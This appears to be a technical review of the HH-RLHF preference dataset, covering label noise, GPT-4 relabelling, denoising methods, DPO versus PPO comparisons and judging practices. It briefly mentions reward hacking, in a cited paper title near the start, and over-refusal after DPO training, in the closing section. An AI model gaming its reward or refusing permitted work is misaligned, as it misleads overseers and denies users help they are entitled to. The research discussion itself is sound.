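Many papers on noise-resistant training test their methods by flipping labels at random. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) follows what it calls a standard protocol, swapping the labels on a fixed share of randomly chosen pairs. Success on this test shows that a method can withstand clerical errors, but it gives little evidence that the method can handle the "cognitive errors and social biases" that *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy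 Preferences* (2026) names as sources of noise.

### Relabelling the pairs with GPT-4

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, tried to clean HH-RLHF by having GPT-4 judge every pair four times. They kept a pair if GPT-4 picked the same reply at least three times, whether or not it was the one the worker had chosen. They dropped pairs that split two against two, pairs with a toxic chosen reply, and pairs whose replies were identical or empty. They called the result CHH-RLHF. The counts in their appendix show how often GPT-4 disagreed with the workers on the pairs they kept:

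| Test set | Pairs kept | GPT-4 disagreed with the worker | Dropped as toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, base | 2,245 | 24% | 18 |
| Helpfulness, rejection-sampled | 2,591 | 32% | 19 |
| Harmlessness, base | 1,284 | 38% | 903 |
| Helpfulness, online | 1,063 | 45% | 6 |

Cleaning removed 39% of the harmlessness test pairs as toxic. Chehbouni and colleagues hand-labelled a similar share of the chosen harmlessness conversations, 43.7%, as harmful.

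GPT-4 is just another judge, so the disagreement rates are not error rates. Liu and colleagues told it to weigh helpfulness and harmlessness equally, but each worker had judged only one of them. The prompt template also always put the worker's choice first, which would have hidden some disagreement if GPT-4 tended to favour the first reply. Asking four times reduces random variation in the answers but does not remove such a bias.

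If 45% of the online labels were wrong at random, no reward model could score much above 55% on them. Anthropic's reward model scored 67%, so the workers' disagreement with GPT-4 must come partly from consistent preferences that GPT-4 did not share.

CHH-RLHF also appears to contain less data than described. Its training counts, including dropped pairs, add up to 76,256, less than half of the 160,800 in the HH-RLHF release. Liu and colleagues say that their "mixed" test set combines all four subsets, but its 5,103 pairs match the total for the base and rejection-sampled helpfulness test sets (2,354 + 2,749). The training sets of those two subsets total 96,256 pairs, exactly 20,000 more than the CHH-RLHF training count. Only 39 of the mixed pairs were toxic, compared with 903 in the harmlessness test set alone. Most likely, the researchers started from rm-static, a derivative of HH-RLHF that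 they link to in a footnote, and the training and mixed test sets contain no harmlessness pairs. This is worth checking before using either set as a source of cleaned harmlessness data.

On the cleaned mixed test set, Liu and colleagues measured accuracies of 66.5% for a reward model based on GPT-J, 72.2% for Pythia-6.9B and 80.2% for Starling-34B. Starling may lead partly because GPT-4 supplied the test labels and Starling's developers trained it on Nectar, a dataset of replies ranked by GPT-4. On four older test sets in *RewardBench*, which mostly reflect human preferences, Starling-34B averaged 71.4%, behind seven smaller models. That comparison may be unfair to Starling. Lambert and colleagues note that some high-scoring models had been trained on the training data that accompanies these test sets, while the Starling models had not.

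### Finding and repairing bad labels

Wang and colleagues looked for bad labels using only reward models. They trained ten on the same HH-RLHF pairs in different random orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected reply's score from the chosen reply's and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, meaning that the models scored the rejected reply higher on average even after training on the opposite label.

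The 25% figure is how often the ten models disagreed with their own training labels, which is not the same as the noise rate. Some of the labels they disagreed with are mistakes, but others may be sound judgements that the models failed to learn, or the choices of workers with unusual tastes.

To check the method, the researchers sorted held-out pairs by score gap and had GPT-4 label them. GPT-4 agreed with the workers on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the most negative gaps, 54.4% of those near zero and 95.6% of the 500 with the largest positive gaps. In one pair with a strongly negative gap, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test, and the worker preferred "That's a tough one" to a sensible list of strategies. The score gap is therefore useful for finding mistakes at the extremes, but near zero GPT-4 agreed with the workers only slightly more often than chance.

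The researchers then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. The models trained on the two tenths with the lowest gaps did worse than guessing on held-out pairs, and those trained on the next two had about 50% accuracy. Flipping the labels in the lowest two tenths made them useful for training. This improvement doesn't establish that the original labels were errors, because flipping a minority preference to match the majority would also raise accuracy on pairs that mostly follow the majority.

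A gentler repair is label smoothing, which treats a label as probably right instead of certainly right:

loss = −(1 − α) log p − α log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the worker's choice, and α is the allowance for error. The ordinary loss keeps falling as the score gap widens. With α set to 0.1, the loss is lowest when p is 90%, which corresponds to a gap of about 2.2 points, and it rises if the gap widens further.

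Reward models trained with flipped or softened labels were less accurate than the ordinary model on the original held-out labels, but steadier on pairs labelled by GPT-4 and on pairs where GPT-4 and the workers agreed. A method that removes real noise can therefore lower accuracy on the released test set, so a paper about denoising needs a second test set with checked labels.

The repaired reward models also made PPO more stable, even without a penalty for drifting from the reference model. GPT-4 judged the resulting policies clearly better on harmful prompts but only slightly better on ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues published HH-RLHF with their score gaps added, which gives users a rough substitute for the preference strengths that Anthropic left out.

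*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives a higher noise estimate. It used Cleanlab, a tool for finding suspicious labels, and flagged 38.97% of 321,600 HH-RLHF samples. That total is exactly twice the number of training pairs, so the paper seems to have run Cleanlab on each text separately. Such a method will flag many correct labels, because a chosen reply only has to be better than the rejected one. *CleanRM* (2026) instead uses a small set of trusted comparisons to correct training on the rest. A team that has time to check a few hundred pairs carefully could try this, and would also have a better test set.

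### Does higher accuracy produce a better policy?

Liu and colleagues trained one chatbot, Alpaca-7B, with PPO against four reward models of about the same size. Human judges then compared its replies with the chosen replies in the dataset.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the cleaned mixed set | Policy won | Policy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46.3% | 51% | 25% |
| Ziya-7B | 70.2% | 58% | 22% |
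| Pythia-6.9B | 72.2% | 80% | 8% |
| Starling-7B | 78.2% | 80% | 2% |

More accurate reward models generally gave better policies, but the gains were not proportional. Ziya and Pythia differed by 2 points in accuracy, while their policies' win rates differed by 22 points. Starling was a further 6 points more accurate, but its policy won no more often, though it lost less often. The policy trained against Beaver won about half its comparisons even though Beaver's accuracy was below chance. This win rate probably reflects the quality of the dataset's chosen replies more than the quality of Beaver.

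The researchers also found that DPO scored 0.3 to 0.8 points higher on Starling-34B's scale with the cleaned pairs than with the original ones. GPT-4 had influenced both the cleaned labels and the judge, so people need to confirm this result.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher accuracy on RewardBench was associated with worse performance after RLHF. RewardBench includes 6,192 of Anthropic's helpfulness test pairs in a group of older datasets that counts half as much as its other categories, partly because the data are noisy. For its successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues collected new prompts from people instead of reusing existing ones. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original, and their scores closely track the performance of the resulting policies.

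## Using the dataset for DPO and judging the results

Classic RLHF fits a reward model to the pairs and then trains a policy against its scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. HH-RLHF was one of its three test cases, and many later papers copied both the method and the choice of dataset.

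### How DPO turns pairs into a loss

DPO has the same goal as PPO: a high average reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. A number called β sets the size of the penalty. For any reward r, the policy that best meets this goal has an exact formula:

π(reply) = π_ref(reply) × exp(r(reply) / β) / Z

Here π(reply) is the policy's probability of producing a whole reply to a given prompt, and π_ref(reply) is the reference model's probability for the same reply. The best policy is the reference model with high-reward replies made more likely, and the change is larger when β is small. Z is a normalising term that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is impractical to compute because it requires summing over every possible reply.

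Rearranging the formula gives the reward that a policy implies:

r(reply) = β log(π(reply) / π_ref(reply)) + β log Z

Z depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both replies in a pair. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so Z cancels. What remains is the ordinary reward-model loss with log-ratios in place of scores:

margin = β × [log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))]

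loss = log(1 + exp(−margin))

Suppose β is 0.1, the usual setting in work on HH-RLHF, and the log-ratios are +2 for the chosen reply and −3 for the rejected one. The policy is then about 7 times as likely as the reference model to write the chosen reply, and a twentieth as likely to write the rejected one. The margin is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and the loss is 0.474.

The weight 1 / (1 + exp(margin)), which is 0.378 here, scales a pair's effect on the policy. Every pair starts training with a weight of 0.5, and the weight shrinks as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important. A simpler method that only raises the probability of chosen replies and lowers that of rejected ones produced strings of repeated words when they tried it on summaries.

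If the label on this pair is flipped, the margin becomes −0.5, the loss 0.974 and the weight 0.622. At this point in training, a mislabelled pair affects the update about 1.6 times as much as a correctly labelled one. If 25% of the labels on similar pairs are wrong, the opposing updates cancel out at a margin of 1.1, where the policy implies a 75% chance that people prefer the better reply. This assumes the policy treats similar pairs alike instead of memorising individual labels.

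### The original experiment on HH-RLHF

DPO works best when the reference model resembles the model that generated the replies. No such model was public for HH-RLHF, so Rafailov and colleagues first trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, to imitate the chosen replies, although Anthropic had warned against using the dataset for supervised training. They then used the resulting model as both the starting point and the reference model for DPO.

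The DPO policy replied to test prompts that each contained a single human message. GPT-4 compared each reply with the dataset's chosen reply, shown in random order, and picked the more helpful one. The policy won more often than it lost. The paper shows these win rates only in a chart, so exact comparison with later work is difficult.

DPO also matched or beat best-of-128 sampling, in which the fine-tuned model generates 128 replies and a reward model picks the best. That is a demanding baseline, and far too slow for ordinary use. Training a model to imitate the chosen replies, without DPO, did not produce a policy that beat those replies.

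The comparison with PPO is much weaker. The researchers used a public model that someone else had trained on HH-RLHF with PPO, and they found no prompt or sampling setting with which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B. This probably reflects a failed training run more than a limit of PPO. They treated best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO, which is reasonable but doesn't test PPO itself.

The human check of GPT-4's judgements was also indirect, because it used summaries of Reddit posts rather than chat replies. When people compared DPO summaries with PPO ones, GPT-4 agreed with them 67% or 70% of the time, depending on its instructions, and people agreed with one another 65% of the time. Chat replies may be harder to judge because they contain factual claims that aren't in the prompt. In one published example, a user asks what brought the United States into World War II. GPT-4 rightly preferred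 the chosen reply to a rambling, partly invented one from the DPO policy, but it also called the chosen reply accurate. That reply puts Pearl Harbor "a full month" before the country officially entered the war, although Congress declared war on Japan the day after the attack.

Later work has nonetheless relied on the result. Chehbouni and colleagues chose DPO for their audit partly because of its reported advantage on this dataset. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, 2026), a theoretical study of DPO on data spread across many users, repeats the claim that DPO matches or outperforms PPO.

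### A stronger test of PPO

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on the full dataset with each method, DPO and PPO. They also tried iterative DPO, in which the policy writes new replies, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the new pairs. They scored the results with a public Open Assistant reward model that was not used in training, and had GPT-4 compare replies to 100 test queries.

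| Policy | Reward score | Against chosen replies (win / tie / loss) | Against the starting model (win / tie / loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.718 | 57 / 21 / 22 | 58 / 29 / 13 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 55 / 18 / 27 | 54 / 33 / 13 |
| DPO | 0.611 | 55 / 21 / 24 | 53 / 31 / 16 |

The starting model scored 0.532. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, PPO won 42 times and DPO won 30, with 28 ties. When human raters judged, PPO won 45 times and DPO won 29, with 26 ties.

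PPO's lead is plausible but uncertain. If the two policies were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 42 to 30 would happen by chance about one time in five. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on only 60% of comparisons, compared with about 35% expected by chance if ties count as a third outcome. The reward scores, GPT-4 and the human raters all favored PPO. The result is good evidence against a general advantage for DPO on HH-RLHF, and weaker evidence for a large advantage for PPO.

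Careful tuning explains little of PPO's lead here. A basic version of PPO already scored 0.706, and three improvements that helped a great deal with writing code raised this only to 0.718. The training data mattered more. When trained on the helpfulness base subset alone, DPO scored 0.544, barely above the starting model, and PPO scored 0.602.

Xu and colleagues argue that DPO has too little control over replies missing from the dataset. In the worked example above, log-ratios of −1 and −6, which mean that both replies have become less likely, would give the same margin as +2 and −3. The lost probability goes to replies that no worker compared. In their extreme example, the reference model never writes a third reply, yet a policy that writes it 90% of the time can still minimise the DPO loss. Real language models give every reply some probability, so the example overstates the danger. PPO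 has some protection because the policy writes new replies during training, and the reward model and drift penalty apply to them.

The starting model can also make a large difference to DPO's results. Xu and colleagues ran DPO on SafeRLHF, a later safety dataset, once from a general instruction-following model and once from the same model after further training on the dataset's safe replies. The further training raised the share of safe replies after DPO from 55.4% to 71.8%, while PPO stayed above 99% from both starting models. A paper that compares two versions of DPO should therefore start both from the same model.

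### What "trained on HH-RLHF" can mean

Two papers from 2026 use the dataset very differently. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* trains a small model on 30% of the human labels, uses it to relabel the remaining pairs, and gives more weight in DPO to the pairs where the small model is confident. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the policy unchanged and uses a reward model to steer its word choice during generation.

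| Work | What it takes from HH-RLHF | What the policy must beat | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | About 170,000 pairs; single-turn test prompts | The chosen reply | GPT-4, on helpfulness |
| Xu and colleagues | About 170,000 pairs; 100 test queries | The chosen reply, the starting model or another policy | GPT-4, people and a reward model |
| *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence* | 70,781 training pairs, with samples over 512 tokens removed | The starting model | A reward model |
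| Wang, Lin and colleagues | Prompts; 300 test prompts per GPT-4 comparison | Replies from other steering methods | A reward model and GPT-4 |

In the reward-shaping experiments, the scores come from existing reward models, not directly from the choices of Anthropic's workers. The results show how well a method works on this kind of prompt but provide little evidence about the preference labels.

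*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence* probably used only the base subset, which would explain why about half of its pairs concern harmlessness, compared with a quarter of the full release. The main text reverses the length rule, describing the removal of samples with *fewer* than 512 tokens, while the appendix describes removing longer ones. It also equates 20% of the dataset with 34,000 labels, which is correct for the full release, but 20% of the filtered data is only about 14,000.

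Descriptions of the labels can also be misleading. The same paper describes the workers as assessing which reply is more helpful or harmless, and Rafailov and colleagues call the chosen reply "human-preferred". Both omit that the red-teaming labels are reversed, so anyone who reuses a paper's code should print a few harmlessness pairs to check that the less harmful reply is in the chosen field.

HH-RLHF also lacks worker identities, which some methods need. Jiang's analysis gives each user a separate set of preferences and assumes that pairs are independent or only mildly dependent. A researcher who tests such a method on HH-RLHF has to invent the users. Pairs from the same conversation also share much of their text, so splitting them among invented users would make those users look more alike than real ones.

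### What changes a win rate

GPT-4's judgments depend partly on its instructions. In the study of summaries, it preferred longer and more repetitive text than people did. When Rafailov and colleagues told it to favor concise summaries, DPO's win rate against PPO rose from 47% to 54%, closer to the 58% from human judges. For HH-RLHF, they asked GPT-4 only which reply was more helpful and did not mention length or harm. Xu and colleagues used the same instructions. If their 100 queries followed the mix of the full test set, about 27 came from red teaming, where the more helpful reply may be the more harmful one.

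Counting ties as successes can also make a result look better than it is. Wang, Lin and colleagues do this in their "win-tie rate". By that measure, DPO scored 58% against PPO in the comparison it lost by 42 to 30. On HH-RLHF, their method's win-tie rates against the ordinary versions of the same steering methods ranged from 59.3% to 69.0%. At 59.3%, the method lost 40.7% of comparisons, so if more than about 19% were ties, it lost more often than it won.

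The meaning of a tie varies as well. Wang, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 score each reply from 1 to 10, so a tie means equal scores. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to pick a winner twice, with the replies in opposite orders, and recorded a tie when the answers conflicted. So in their 28 ties between PPO and DPO, the order of the replies decided the verdict.

A weak baseline can hide differences between good policies. PPO and DPO won 57% and 55% of their comparisons with the chosen replies, but the gap was wider when they were compared directly with each other. The chosen replies come from Anthropic's models of 2021 and 2022, so they are now easy to beat.

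Using the starting model as the baseline causes a different problem, because win rates against different starting models are hard to compare. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence*, a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on human labels beat its starting model 71.5% of the time, while a 13-billion-parameter one did so only 56.9% of the time. The larger policy is not necessarily worse, because its starting model may be harder to beat. The paper's main comparison has a similar weakness if each policy is scored against its own starting model. The policies trained on human labels start from a model that imitates the replies humans chose, while those trained on machine labels start from one that imitates the replies the small model chose.

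Reward models and other judges can rank policies differently. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, iterative DPO raised the reward score from 0.611 to 0.678, but its win rate against the chosen replies, as judged by GPT-4, was no higher than ordinary DPO's. The risk of such a mismatch is greater when the same reward model both guides a method and scores it. Wang, Lin and colleagues used one reward model for both purposes in their main results, although they also ran checks with GPT-4 and a second reward model.

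Finally, small gains need repeated runs to confirm them. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence* reports one run per setting. For a 7-billion-parameter policy trained on human labels, it lists win rates of 61.8% and 71.1% in two tables that seem to describe the same set-up. This unexplained 9.3-point gap is more than twice the 4.1-point gain of the paper's own method, which scored 75.2%, over the higher figure. Against policies trained on all the human labels, the method gained 2.5 points with this model but lost 2.0 points with the 1.3-billion-parameter one. The claim that machine labels beat human ones on the combined dataset is therefore uncertain.

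### Why researchers still use it

HH-RLHF is free to download, has human labels, and covers two goals that can conflict, helpfulness and harmlessness. Researchers have also published results on it for years, which gives someone testing a new loss function a strong reason to use it even if its replies are poor.

Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 of the most relevant papers that cite Anthropic's original work, as ranked by Google Scholar. Fewer than half were about safety. Most used the dataset as a benchmark for learning from preferences, or cited the work as background. Half mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, often as an unavoidable result of making models safer. However, the over-refusal seen after DPO may come partly from poor data. The ranking favours well-cited papers, so the survey describes influential work better than typical work.

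Newer datasets fix some of these problems and introduce others. UltraFeedback has 64,000 prompts, each with four replies from a range of models, and GPT-4 scored the replies on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. A popular version pairs the highest-scored reply, as chosen, with a random one of the other three, as rejected. The replies are more varied than those in HH-RLHF, but the labels reflect GPT-4's preferences. Using GPT-4 to judge a policy trained on these labels partly tests whether the policy has learned to produce replies that GPT-4 scores highly.

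The Stanford Human Preferences dataset does not use machine labels. Its 385,000 preferences between human-written Reddit comments are inferred from votes and posting times. But votes reflect what a community enjoys reading, and the dataset has no separate labels for harm.

SafeRLHF, with more than 30,000 entries, is the closest replacement for the harmlessness half. It labels each pair separately for helpfulness and safety, and marks whether each reply is safe. Users can therefore find pairs in which both replies are unsafe, which HH-RLHF does not identify. When Xu and colleagues removed those pairs before DPO, the share of safe replies rose from 71.8% to 80.8%, and helpfulness improved too. When they also removed pairs with two safe replies, the share rose to 95.8%, but the policy was less helpful than one trained on the unfiltered data.

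A newer dataset is usually better for training a chatbot that people will use. HH-RLHF is more useful for testing how a method performs on data with real human disagreement, or for comparing the method with earlier work under the same conditions.

### What a paper should report

A reader needs the following details to interpret a result on HH-RLHF:

- The subsets used, the number of pairs left after each filter, and whether the data is the original release or a derivative.
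- How the paper split the data, and whether pairs from one conversation stayed together.
- The starting model, and whether it first learned to imitate the chosen replies.
- The value of β, the number of passes over the data, and the variation between repeated runs.
- The number of test prompts, and how many come from red teaming.
- The baseline reply, including the model and sampling settings that produced it.
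- The judge's exact version and instructions, the handling of reply order, and separate counts of wins, ties and losses.
- Whether the reward model that scored the replies also guided or labelled the training.
- A human check on HH-RLHF replies, and the refusal rate on safe prompts.
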